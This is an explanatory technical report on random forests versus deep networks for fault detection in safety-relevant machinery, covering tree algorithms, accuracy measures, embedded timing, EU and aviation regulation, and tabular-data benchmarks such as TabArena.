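# Random forests and deep networks for fault detection in safety-relevant systems

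## What is fault detection, and how does a random forest do it?

A random forest is a machine-learning method that sorts cases into classes by a vote among many decision trees, each grown on a slightly different version of the same data. Engineers often use it for fault detection, which means deciding from measurements whether a machine, vehicle or plant is working normally. The main alternative is the deep network, a neural network with several layers, which can learn directly from raw sensor signals. Where an undetected fault could hurt someone, many engineers prefer the forest because they expect it to be easier to explain and more dependable.

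### Faults in machines and in their sensors

The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from its usual condition, and a failure as a permanent loss of the ability to do a required job. A small pit in a bearing's raceway is a fault, and the bearing has failed once it seizes. Fault detection establishes whether and when a fault is present. Fault diagnosis also establishes which fault it is, and often where it is and how large. A classifier used for detection chooses between the labels "normal" and "faulty", while one used for diagnosis chooses among "normal" and several named faults.

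Sometimes the broken part is the sensor. *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Jombo, Zhang and Lu, 2024) lists nine kinds of sensor fault, four of which are very common. If a tank stays at 80 degrees, a thermometer with a bias fault always reads 83, while one with drift reads 80 in January and gradually rises to 83 by June. A stuck thermometer keeps reading 80 even as the tank cools, and a noise fault makes the reading fluctuate far more than it used to.

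A sensor fault can do as much damage as a machine fault if software acts on it. On 29 July 1985, one of the Space Shuttle Challenger's three main engines shut down about six minutes after launch. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) gave failed sensors as the probable cause of the shutdown command, so the engine itself was probably healthy. According to AmericaSpace's *‘Going to Spain’* (2015), one of the two channels that measured a fuel pump's discharge temperature had begun to drift about two minutes after launch. Mission Control had the crew select an "Abort to Orbit". Jombo and colleagues consider distinguishing sensor faults from machine faults to be the most significant challenge in their field.

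The classical method of fault detection uses a mathematical model of the system and no machine learning. Software compares each measurement with the model's prediction and raises an alarm when the difference, called the residual, grows too large. Forests and neural networks are data-driven methods, which need past measurements instead of equations. A forest used as a classifier also needs labels, so somebody has to mark which periods in the data were normal and which were faulty.

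### Advice and shutdown

Whether a detector is safety-relevant depends on what happens as a result of its output. Under one legal test, in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its malfunction would endanger them. AI used only for user assistance, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A forest that helps a workshop decide which pump to service next month would normally fall outside the definition, but it would be covered if its output operated the pump's emergency stop. According to the European Parliament, the Act's high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products as safety components.

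In process plants, an alarm calls a human operator, who decides what to do, and a trip shuts the process down automatically. Designers typically arrange for a "pre-trip" alarm to sound first, as the consulting engineer Foord explains in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction*. This gives the operator a chance to correct the problem before the trip stops production.

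Alarms also differ in how much safety depends on them. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (2020), separates general alarms, such as those for equipment reliability, from alarms that a site relies on to reduce the risk of a major accident. If the site claims that an alarm cuts the risk by more than a factor of ten, the whole chain from sensor to operator to valve must have a probability below 0.1 of failing when needed. The industry association EEMUA uses the same threshold to define a *Safety Related Alarm*. If a detector catches 95% of faults, the operator responds correctly to 90% of alarms, and the two kinds of error are independent, the chain fails 14.5% of the time, which is too often to support the claim.

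False alarms also do more harm when an alarm triggers a more drastic response. A false advisory alarm takes up an hour of a technician's time, while a false trip stops the plant. On Challenger, a false trip shut down an engine during ascent.

### Turning a signal into a table

A random forest works on a table in which each row is one case and each column is one feature. A vibration sensor instead produces a long series of readings, perhaps 10,000 a second for months. So the engineer cuts the signal into windows, say one second long, and computes a few summary numbers for each. Each window's numbers, with the label "normal" or "faulty", make up one row.

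Two of the most common features for vibration are the root mean square and the kurtosis. For n readings x₁ to xₙ, the root mean square is √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n), which measures the overall strength of the vibration. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the readings' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is about 3 for ordinary bell-shaped noise and rises steeply when a few readings lie very far from the mean. In a window of 100 readings that alternate between +1 and −1, both features equal 1. If two sharp knocks change one +1 to +10 and one −1 to −10, the root mean square rises only to about 1.7, but the kurtosis rises to about 22.6. This is why engineers like to include kurtosis when they look for the repeated small impacts of a damaged bearing.

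Other features describe frequency. The fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, calculates how strong each frequency is in a window, and the engineer can record the frequency and height of each of the tallest peaks. A shaft that turns at 1,500 revolutions a minute turns 25 times a second, so if it is unbalanced, it tends to produce a peak at 25 hertz.

The four sensor faults also change simple features. Bias shifts the mean, drift gives the signal a slope (usually visible only over windows much longer than a second), a stuck value reduces the standard deviation to zero, and a noise fault raises it. But a tank that really is hotter could also shift the mean. To tell this from bias, the table needs another column, such as the reading of a second thermometer.

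This matters for the later comparison with deep networks because a forest cannot recover information that the features leave out. For example, two windows that contain the same readings in a different order have identical root mean square and kurtosis, so any information in the order is lost.

### A single decision tree

A decision tree classifies a row by testing its features one after another until it reaches a leaf, which has a class assigned to it. The learning algorithm chooses the tests from the labelled data using a measure of how mixed a group of rows is, usually Gini impurity. If a share p of the rows is normal and a share q is faulty, the impurity is 1 − p² − q². This is the chance of mislabelling a randomly drawn row if its label is chosen at random in the same proportions. A group with only one class has impurity zero.

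Suppose a node, meaning a point in the tree where a group of rows waits for a test, holds 80 normal and 20 faulty windows. Its impurity is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. The algorithm tries the test "vibration above 5":

| Group | Normal | Faulty | Gini impurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All windows | 80 | 20 | 0.32 |
| Vibration 5 or below | 78 | 4 | 0.09 |
| Vibration above 5 | 2 | 16 | 0.20 |

The first branch receives 82 of the 100 windows and the second 18, so the weighted impurity after the split is 0.82 × 0.093 + 0.18 × 0.198, or about 0.11. The test has removed roughly two thirds of the impurity. The algorithm makes this calculation for every feature and every possible cut-off, and keeps the test with the largest drop in impurity. It then repeats the search inside each branch, never revising an earlier choice.

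If nothing stops it, the tree keeps splitting until every leaf holds one class. The four faulty windows on the quiet side will eventually get leaves of their own, even if they ended up there through a labelling mistake. Such a tree classifies its training data perfectly but new data much less well. It is also unstable, because changing a few training rows can change the first test and everything below it. Statisticians say that deep trees have low bias and high variance, meaning that they are right on average over many possible training sets but any one tree may be far off.

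### Growing the forest

The solution is to grow many unstable trees and combine them. In *Random Decision Forests* (1995), Ho grew each tree on the full training set but gave it only a random selection of the features. She used 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, with 100 or 200 features per tree. Each tree fitted the training images perfectly, yet accuracy on the test images rose almost continuously as she added trees. Designers at the time expected a more complex classifier to overfit eventually.

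The version in general use comes from *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001). It combines bagging, Breiman's earlier method of giving each tree a random resample of the rows, with a random choice of features, now made afresh at every node. For a table of N rows and p features, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw N rows at random from the table, with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all. This is a bootstrap sample.
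2. Grow a tree on that sample. At each node, pick m of the p features at random and search for the best test among those m only.
3. Keep splitting until the leaves are pure or very small, and do not prune the tree afterwards.
4. Repeat until there are B trees. To classify a new row, run it through all of them and count the votes.

The usual default for m in classification is the square root of p, so with 36 features there are six candidates at each node. Breiman found that the exact number had little effect on error rates. Using a single random feature per node instead of a larger group changed them by less than one percentage point on average.

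He compared his forests with the individual trees inside them on 19 datasets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one. The error fell from 31.7% to 15.9% on a set of sonar echoes and from 30.4% to 3.4% on spoken vowels. These gaps somewhat overstate the forest's advantage, since a tree grown on a resample with restricted features is weaker than the best single tree one could build. The chapter *Random Forests* in the standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) shows what the random feature subsets add to bagging. In a test on email spam, bagging alone misclassified 5.4% of messages and a random forest 4.88%.

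### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

Suppose that each tree's prediction has variance σ² and that any two trees have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of B trees is then

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of B predictions, which consists of B variance terms of σ² and B(B − 1) covariance terms of ρσ². Averaging the predictions divides this total by B². For classification, the formula applies to the share of trees that vote "faulty".

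Only the second term shrinks as the forest grows. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.55 for ten trees and still 0.5005 for a thousand. With ρ = 0.05, it is 0.145 for ten trees and 0.051 for a thousand. Adding trees past a certain size is therefore pointless, and in the examples of Hastie and colleagues the error levelled off at about 200 trees. Making the trees less alike reduces the variance further, which is the purpose of the random feature subsets. If one vibration feature is much stronger than the rest, nearly all bagged trees will split on it first. Random subsets leave that feature out at most nodes, so the trees also use other features.

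Hastie and colleagues point out that the trees are independent draws once the training table is fixed, so the correlation ρ comes only from the table they share. No amount of randomness in the algorithm can remove this source. A larger forest therefore averages out the variation from resampling but not the variation from which data were collected. If all the faulty windows came from one pump, every tree has learned about faults only from that pump.

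Hiding features also makes each tree less accurate. Breiman expressed this trade-off as an upper bound on the forest's error rate, ρ̄(1 − s²)/s². Here s, the strength, is the average margin by which votes for the right class exceed votes for the wrong class with the most votes, and ρ̄ is an average correlation between trees. He thought the bound was probably loose, and it is mainly useful for showing that strength and correlation matter.

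Researchers still disagree about why the random subsets work so well. Hastie and colleagues credited lower variance alone. Liu and Mazumder (2024), in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, argue that the subsets also lower bias by helping a forest pick up patterns that bagging misses. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025) reports no complete consensus and notes that Breiman suspected the subsets affected bias but could not explain how.

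*When do Random Forests work?* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) compared forests with plain bagging in simulated regression problems. Forests tended to do better when the data were noisy or the features were correlated, and bagging tended to do better when many features were irrelevant or had extreme values. Vibration tables usually have strongly correlated columns, since root mean square, standard deviation and peak value rise and fall together, so they suit a forest in that respect. Adding hundreds of speculative features in the hope that some will help makes them less suitable. In one simulation by Hastie and colleagues, with two useful features and 150 useless ones, a node had only a 15% chance of having a useful feature available for its split. The forest did much worse than gradient-boosted trees, which are grown one after another to correct earlier errors. With six useful features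 and 100 useless ones, the chance was 46%, and the forest was competitive with the boosted trees.

### Out-of-bag error

Bootstrap sampling leaves some rows out of each tree's training data, so accuracy can be tested without a separate test set. With N rows, the chance that a given row is not drawn is 1 − 1/N for a single draw and (1 − 1/N)^N for all N draws. For 100 rows this is 0.366, and as N grows it approaches 1/e, about 0.368. Each tree is therefore trained without about 37% of the rows, which Breiman rounded to one third.

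The out-of-bag error estimates the forest's error as the share of training rows it misclassifies when only the trees whose samples missed a row vote on it. Breiman cited his earlier experiments as evidence that this estimate is as accurate as one from a separate test set the same size as the training set. It is slightly too high in a small forest, because only about a third of the trees vote on each row. The left-out rows are also used to calculate one of the standard measures of feature importance.

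The estimate is reliable only if the rows are independent, but in sensor data, two neighbouring one-second windows from the same recording are nearly identical. If a tree's sample leaves out one of them, it very likely includes the other.

### What deep networks take as input

A neural network passes numbers through successive layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on labelled examples. Networks differ mainly in the input they take. A plain multilayer network takes a list of numbers of fixed length, so it can use the same table of features as a forest. A convolutional network slides small filters along a raw signal, or across an image of how the signal's frequencies change over time, and learns which local shapes matter, so it needs no hand-made features.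 A recurrent network, such as the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, processes readings in order and carries a running summary from one step to the next, which suits faults that show up as a sequence. Jombo and colleagues cite a convolutional network for sensor faults in an aircraft engine and an LSTM for sensor faults in an underwater vehicle.

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose an engineer used the single test "vibration above 5" as a complete fault detector. It would classify 94 of the 100 windows in the worked split correctly, but a detector that never raises an alarm would still get 80 right. Three other measures are more informative than the number of correct classifications.

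- Recall is the share of faults caught. The test catches 16 of 20, so its recall is 80%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real. Of the 18 alarms 16 are real, which makes 89%, though this figure would drop sharply if faults were rarer than one window in five.
- The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, here 2 of 80, or 2.5%.

At a false alarm rate of 2.5% and one window a second, a healthy pump would set off an alarm every 40 seconds on average. Under the industry guideline that Foord quotes, the long-term rate is manageable for one operator if it stays below one alarm every five minutes from all equipment together. Engineers therefore often require several suspicious windows in a row before an alarm sounds.

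Recall and the false alarm rate both depend on the alarm threshold. A forest's score for a window is the fraction of trees that vote "faulty", so 150 votes out of 500 give a score of 0.3. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 will catch more faults but also cause more false alarms. The AUC, short for area under the curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a random faulty case above a random normal one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The one-test detector, which gives every window one of only two scores, reaches 0.89. AUC is convenient for comparing models, but it includes thresholds at which the alarm would sound almost constantly, so operators also need to know the recall at a false alarm rate they can tolerate.

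## Why do engineers choose random forests where safety matters?

Engineers choose random forests because they expect them to learn from few labelled faults, need little tuning, train on an ordinary processor and run quickly on a small embedded chip. This holds in part, mainly for small devices. Engineers also expect regulators and safety assessors to accept a forest more readily than a deep network. The EU's AI Act and the main international and aviation documents give little support for this, because their conditions apply to learned models in general.

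### Few faults, little tuning

Owners of dangerous machinery usually replace parts before they break, so a plant may have years of normal readings and only a handful of labelled faults. A deep network that reads the raw signal has to learn from those few faults both which patterns matter and how to tell normal readings from faulty ones. With a forest, the engineer chooses the features in advance, so the model only has to learn the second. This advantage comes from the features rather than the trees, since a plain multilayer network trained on the same features benefits just as much.

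Forests also do worse when training data are scarce. In *Random Forest on an Embedded Device for Real-time Machine State Classification* (2019), Küppers, Albers and Haselhoff trained forests to recognise what a milling machine was doing. They varied the number of trees, the window length and the number of rows used to grow each tree. Accuracy correlated strongly with the number of rows per tree (0.81), and much less strongly with the number of trees (0.34) and window length (0.28). More data was easy to get by putting the machine into a given state and recording it, but faults such as a cracked shaft are much harder to record.

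Simulation is one way to get around the shortage. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Fault Classification in the Tennessee Eastman Process*, Avanashilingam and Pandiyath Velayudhan, who work for the automation company Yokogawa, used a simulated chemical plant with 20 types of fault and 500 training runs of each. They chose LightGBM, a program for gradient-boosted trees, through what they call an extensive automated search, so using a tree method doesn't always mean little tuning. The claim that little tuning is needed is better founded for random forests, because Breiman found that the number of features per node hardly affected the error.

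### Training and prediction costs

*Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2026) timed several models on one laptop processor, an Intel Core Ultra 7 155U with 32 GB of memory. The models had to detect attacks in records of 5G network traffic, a task that resembles detecting faults from tabular data. The dataset had 1.2 million rows, each labelled benign or malicious, with the features cut down to 20. The study compared XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, with TabNet, a deep network designed for tables.

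| | XGBoost | TabNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time, training and testing | 76 s | 832 s |
| Processor time for training, summed over cores | 941 s | 5,293 s |
| Average prediction time per row | 0.5 µs | 16 µs |
| Attacks missed, of 147,631 | 54 | 126 |
| False alarms, of 95,543 benign rows | 11 | 8 |

The network took eleven times as long overall and thirty times as long per prediction. But fourteen minutes is acceptable for a detector retrained a few times a year, and 16 microseconds is fast enough for nearly any alarm. The prediction times are averages over the whole test set, so a device that handles one row at a time would probably need longer with either model.

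Deep networks vary enormously in how long they take to run. On the same laptop, a general-purpose language model with seven billion parameters took about ten seconds per row, more than 600,000 times as long as TabNet. It was also much less accurate. When the prompt included two labelled examples, it classified all 300 test rows as malicious.

The trees in a random forest don't depend on one another, so a computer with twelve cores can grow twelve at once, whereas XGBoost has to finish each tree before starting the next. But random forests usually contain deeper trees than XGBoost models do. A forest of 500 trees, each 20 levels deep, needs up to 10,000 comparisons per row, and the device has to store every test in every tree. On a small chip, memory may be a tighter limit than speed.

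### A decision in under a millisecond

The milling study by Küppers and colleagues shows how small a working forest can be. Condition monitoring is more precise when it takes into account whether the machine is standing still, spinning freely ("neutral") or cutting metal, but many makers of control units do not release that information. The researchers wanted to infer the machine's state from vibration in less than 1 ms, counted from the first reading in a window.

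The researchers fixed a vibration sensor above the rotating shaft of a milling spindle and connected it to a board with an ARM Cortex-M3 processor running at 120 MHz. The board took about a million readings a second and split them into windows of 512. For each window it computed five features: rotation speed, the mean and variance of the vibration, the number of times the signal crossed a zero level, and the length of the line drawn through the readings. That length is the sum of √((sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁)² + 1) over neighbouring readings, which takes 511 square roots per window. The researchers replaced it with the sum of |sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁|, which is nearly the same when neighbouring readings differ by much more than 1.

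The forest had 27 trees, nine for each of the machine's three states. Each group of nine voted on whether the machine was in that group's state. The researchers trained each tree on only 750 rows and, unlike Breiman, pruned the trees afterwards.

Of the 698 µs total, collecting the readings took 515 µs, computing the features took 159 µs and running the forest took 24 µs, or about 3%.

The test set contained 121,917 windows, only about a minute of signal, all from one spindle either at rest or turning at 5,000 revolutions a minute. The researchers left out transitions between states. The forest recognised every standstill window and 99.9% of the neutral ones, but only 88.1% of the cutting windows, and it classified nearly all the cutting windows it missed as neutral. Average accuracy was 96%.

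These figures are less reassuring if "cutting" is treated as a fault. The false alarm rate would be about 0.04%, or 34 of some 80,000 windows. But the board makes 1,940 decisions a second, so all 34 false alarms would occur within about 41 seconds. The researchers also tried changing the reported state only after more than one matching prediction. Average accuracy rose to 99.8% and the share of misclassified cutting windows fell to 0.57%, but each decision then took 1.214 ms, which exceeded the limit.

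Küppers and colleagues showed that a forest fits, but they ran no neural network on the board to see whether one would fit too. Rough arithmetic suggests that the answer depends on the network's input. A small network that takes the same five features, with a hidden layer of 16 units and three outputs, needs 128 multiplications. The forest takes 24 µs, or nearly 2,900 clock cycles, so such a network would probably fit easily. In a convolutional network on the raw signal, a single layer of eight filters, each 16 readings long and applied at every position in the window, needs about 64,000 multiplications. At one per clock cycle, which is optimistic, that takes 530 µs, and with the time for collecting readings the total already exceeds 1 ms. Moving the filters four readings at a time would cut the number of multiplications to a quarter.

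Engineers of real-time systems also need to know the longest time a decision can take. This is easy to bound for both forests and ordinary feed-forward networks. A tree ten levels deep never makes more than ten comparisons, and a feed-forward network performs the same arithmetic on every input, so its running time is at least as predictable as a forest's. The forest's advantage on small hardware is that it needs little computation, especially compared with networks that read raw signals.

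### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Under Article 13, the provider must make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, known limits and any features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Nobody can approve each decision of a detector that trips a machine within a millisecond, so oversight in that case has to mean monitoring the detector's performance and being able to switch it off.

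The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed both articles but did not otherwise change them. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts critical infrastructure in the first group but adds that not every AI system in that sector is high-risk.

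A detector in an Annex I product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an outside body. Even then, the duties do not always come directly from the AI Act. The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of Annex I that already included aviation, where most of the Act does not apply. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

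| Where the detector is a safety component | Source of the duties | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gas, water or electricity supply | AI Act, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| A lift | AI Act, Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| A factory machine | Machinery Regulation, with new AI requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| An aircraft | Aviation rules that take the Act's requirements into account | When the EU adopts them |

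A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a detector before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Articles 13 and 14 do not favour any particular kind of model. The European Union also added a list of codes that describe which AI systems an outside assessor is competent to check. Most of the codes for ordinary machine learning are based on the type of data: structured data, signals and audio, text, or images and video. A random forest and a deep network that read the same table of features would therefore share a code. Symbolic AI and expert systems have a separate code, but a forest learns its rules from data, so it belongs with the networks.

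### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, such as a trip on a pressure vessel, that must work when a dangerous event occurs. Its basic standard for electronics and software is IEC 61508. For conventional software, engineers write a specification and check the code against it, but nobody can fully specify "vibrates like a damaged bearing", which is why a company would want a learned model.

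ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report that offers information and sets no requirements. According to the report, mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. Those bans cover AI technology in general, so an engineer working under one cannot comply by replacing a deep network with a random forest.

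The ISO/IEC report sorts AI technology into classes by whether it could comply with existing safety standards, and into usage levels by its effect on the final system. ISO/IEC considers that compliance can be shown where a known scientific relationship links inputs to outputs, because the model can then be transparent and sufficiently complete. Without a known relationship, compliance is hard to show. A forest that detects imbalance from a vibration peak at the shaft's turning frequency has much more basis in physics than one that uses 300 speculative features, even though the algorithm is the same.

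The report also covers using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. For a fault detector, a fixed pressure limit could trip the plant by itself, while the learned model only warns the operator earlier. The safety claim then depends on the fixed limit, and the choice between forest and network is mostly about performance and cost.

ISO/IEC is preparing more detailed guidance, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give examples of application. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. ISO published a separate specification for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024.

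### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency comes closest to singling out deep networks. In Issue 02 of its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it cited them as an example of techniques that cause "major transparency issues for the end user". It also called explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system and defined it as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how the system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing.

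A forest does not automatically meet that definition. EASA says developers and accident investigators need a very detailed view of the inner workings, while a pilot needs an explanation that fits the operation. A printout of 500 trees might help an investigator but would be useless in a cockpit. The paper does not rule out deep networks. EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box", and in that case it wants them to deal with the remaining risk by other means.

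EASA limits how critical a learned component may be, depending on the type of learning. Aviation assigns equipment a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. For supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, EASA said it would initially accept no learned items at levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, it would accept only level D. The same limit therefore applies to a forest and a deep network trained on the same labelled faults, but a developer who has too few labelled faults and uses unsupervised learning instead faces a stricter limit.

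These documents are still changing. In September, EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that it had published a proposal for detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026. It said it asks for evidence in proportion to the effect on safety. Software tools used by approved organisations may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. This would only partly help an advisory fault detector, because a mechanic can verify each alarm by inspecting the part, but nobody checks the part when the detector gives no alarm unless routine inspections continue.

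The aerospace industry's own standard for machine learning is not finished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aerospace, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing guidelines on developing and assuring systems that use machine learning. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Companies therefore cannot yet justify using a random forest or a deep network by citing a published ED-324.

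### Interpretability as an assumption

Because the rules ask for transparency, a forest would still have an institutional advantage if it were easier to explain. Some studies that recommend tree models assume that it is, a claim this report examines later. Küppers and colleagues chose the forest for its "reliable classification performance while keeping explainability of each prediction", but stated that they had not focused on explaining its decisions. They argued that a person can follow the path through a single tree, and that other methods can calculate how much each feature contributed to a forest's output. They did not test whether a machine operator could use either kind of explanation.

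Avanashilingam and Pandiyath Velayudhan assume that plant operators distrust black-box models. They call their own system "glass-box", although it consists of two sets of boosted trees and its explanations come from SHAP, a separate procedure that divides a prediction among the features after training. SHAP also works on deep networks, so if adding it is enough to make a model "glass-box", operators' distrust of black-box models is not a reason to prefer trees.

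### Advising and acting

Neither detector controlled a real machine. The Yokogawa detector ran on simulated data, and its designers meant it mainly to advise operators, as a step towards autonomous plants. The random forest for milling sent its results to a measuring card for the researchers to record.

Küppers and colleagues proposed that the controller could order an emergency shutdown if all three groups of trees rejected their own state. They did not test this because it might have damaged the equipment. Their results suggest that false shutdowns would have been a problem, since the forest classified four windows as "unknown", all during ordinary cutting. If a single such window had triggered the shutdown, the machine would have stopped needlessly within about a minute of signal. Requiring more than one matching prediction eliminated the unknown windows, but that version missed the 1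 ms limit.

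## How do random forests rank against deep networks on tables in general?

On tables in general, random forests now rank well below the best deep networks, and below gradient-boosted trees too. Tree models were still ahead of networks in 2022, but networks then improved, first through heavy tuning and later through pretraining on artificial tables. The accuracy gap varies a lot between tables, and on a few a forest is as good as any other single model.

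### Tree models ahead in 2022

By 2022, researchers had proposed many networks designed for tables, and most of their papers reported that the networks did at least as well as tree models. But the papers typically used few datasets, and their testing methods differed. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared the two kinds of model on 45 datasets using the same testing procedure.

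They tested random forests and two implementations of gradient-boosted trees against four networks: a plain multilayer network, a ResNet (a multilayer network with shortcuts between layers) and two transformers, the kind of network behind language models. For each dataset, they trained each model about 400 times, first with its default settings and then with randomly chosen ones. To estimate how well a user would do after any given number of runs, they picked the settings from those runs that scored best on validation data and measured them on separate test data. The order of the runs affects the estimate, so they shuffled it 15 times and averaged the results.

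Tree models outperformed deep networks at every tuning budget, and each run was generally faster. The performance gap was wider when the tables had categorical columns, such as the make of a pump, but most of it remained when all the columns were numeric.

Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded several difficulties that are common in fault data. They capped the training sets at 10,000 rows, removed missing values and made the two classes equally large. They also left out time series and tables in which every column holds the same signal from a different sensor. The tables they tested resemble one with a column each for temperature, vibration strength and shaft speed, but not a table of raw readings or one with a single fault per thousand rows.

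### Three reasons for the trees' lead

To find out why trees did better, Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the tables and checked whether the gap grew or shrank.

They first smoothed the training labels, replacing each label with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows. Light smoothing clearly reduced the accuracy of the tree models but hardly affected the networks. The trees were therefore using fine detail in the data that the networks had not learned. A tree's output can jump from "normal" to "faulty" at exactly 80 degrees, whereas networks tend to learn gradual changes.

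Next they tested the effect of uninformative features. A boosted-tree model lost little accuracy when they removed up to half of the columns, starting with the least important, which means many of the columns were of little use. Removing them narrowed the gap between the ResNet and the trees, and adding columns of random noise widened it. Useless features can also hurt forests, as Hastie and colleagues showed in a simulation with 150 of them.

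In the last test, Grinsztajn and colleagues rotated the features of all their datasets at random, which reversed the order, so that the networks beat the trees. If a table has a column v for vibration and a column t for temperature, for example, a rotation might replace them with 0.8v + 0.6t and −0.6v + 0.8t. The new columns contain the same information, but neither has a physical meaning. Rotation makes no difference to a plain network, because it computes weighted sums of its inputs anyway. A tree tests one column at a time, so after rotation the single test "v above 5" becomes a slanting boundary, which the tree can only approximate with a staircase of many tests.

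This also helps explain why irrelevant features harm plain networks so much. A method that treats all rotations alike has to find the original columns before it can discard the irrelevant ones. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite Andrew Ng's proof that, in the worst case, the number of training rows such a method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features.

For fault detection, a forest therefore benefits from features that are each meaningful on their own, such as root mean square or the height of the peak at the shaft's turning frequency. Principal component analysis, a common way to compress sensor data, rotates the features and then drops some of the new columns. An engineer who applies it before growing a forest may lose part of the forest's advantage.

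### Gradient-boosted trees

Gradient boosting starts with the same guess for every row, such as the average. It grows a small tree to predict the errors of that guess and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the guess. It then grows the next tree on the remaining errors. Suppose a bearing is at 90 degrees and the first guess is 70, so the error is 20. If each tree predicts the current error perfectly and the fraction is 0.1, the first tree moves the guess to 72 and leaves an error of 18. After 20 such trees, the error is about 2.4 degrees.

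Unlike a forest's averaging, boosting can correct an error that most of the trees share, but a boosted model may start to fit noise if training goes on too long. CatBoost is a widely used boosting program, like XGBoost and LightGBM, and has special methods for categorical columns.

### TabArena and its Elo scores

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a public leaderboard that they update as new models appear. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51. Most of the others were duplicates, did not come from a real prediction task or had some other defect. The first version compared 16 models.

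For each dataset, they split the rows at random into three parts, train on two and test on the third, rotating the parts so that each serves once as the test set. They repeat this with new random splits, ten times for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for larger ones. Each model therefore gets 30 scores on each smaller dataset and nine on each larger one, which reduces the influence of a lucky split.

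Most models are tested in three forms. The default uses the model's standard settings. The tuned form uses whichever of 201 configurations does best on validation data taken from the training rows. The ensembled form is a weighted average of predictions from several of those configurations.

To combine the results, Erickson and colleagues use Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Each comparison of two models on a dataset counts as a game, and the model with the lower error wins. If model A has rating R_A and model B has R_B, the expected share of wins for A is

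1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, or a 91% win rate. Only differences between ratings matter, so Erickson and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the default random forest at 1000.

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealMLP (network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| TabM (network) | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
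| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| TorchMLP (plain network) | 1067 | 1223 | 1334 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |

The best network is RealMLP, a multilayer network with carefully chosen default settings. It leads the best version of the forest by 368 points, so it should win about 89% of comparisons with the forest (1/(1 + 10^(−0.92))). Its lead over LightGBM is only 37 points, or 55% of comparisons. Boosted trees have therefore roughly kept pace with ordinary networks, while the forest has fallen behind both. Even the explainable boosting machine, a readable model covered in a later section, reached 1292 points.

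Most of RealMLP's lead comes from tuning and ensembling. With default settings, it scored only 45 points more than the best forest. Tuning and ensembling RealMLP took a median of 6,565 seconds of training per 1,000 rows, compared with 373 seconds for the tuned and ensembled forest and less than half a second for the default forest.

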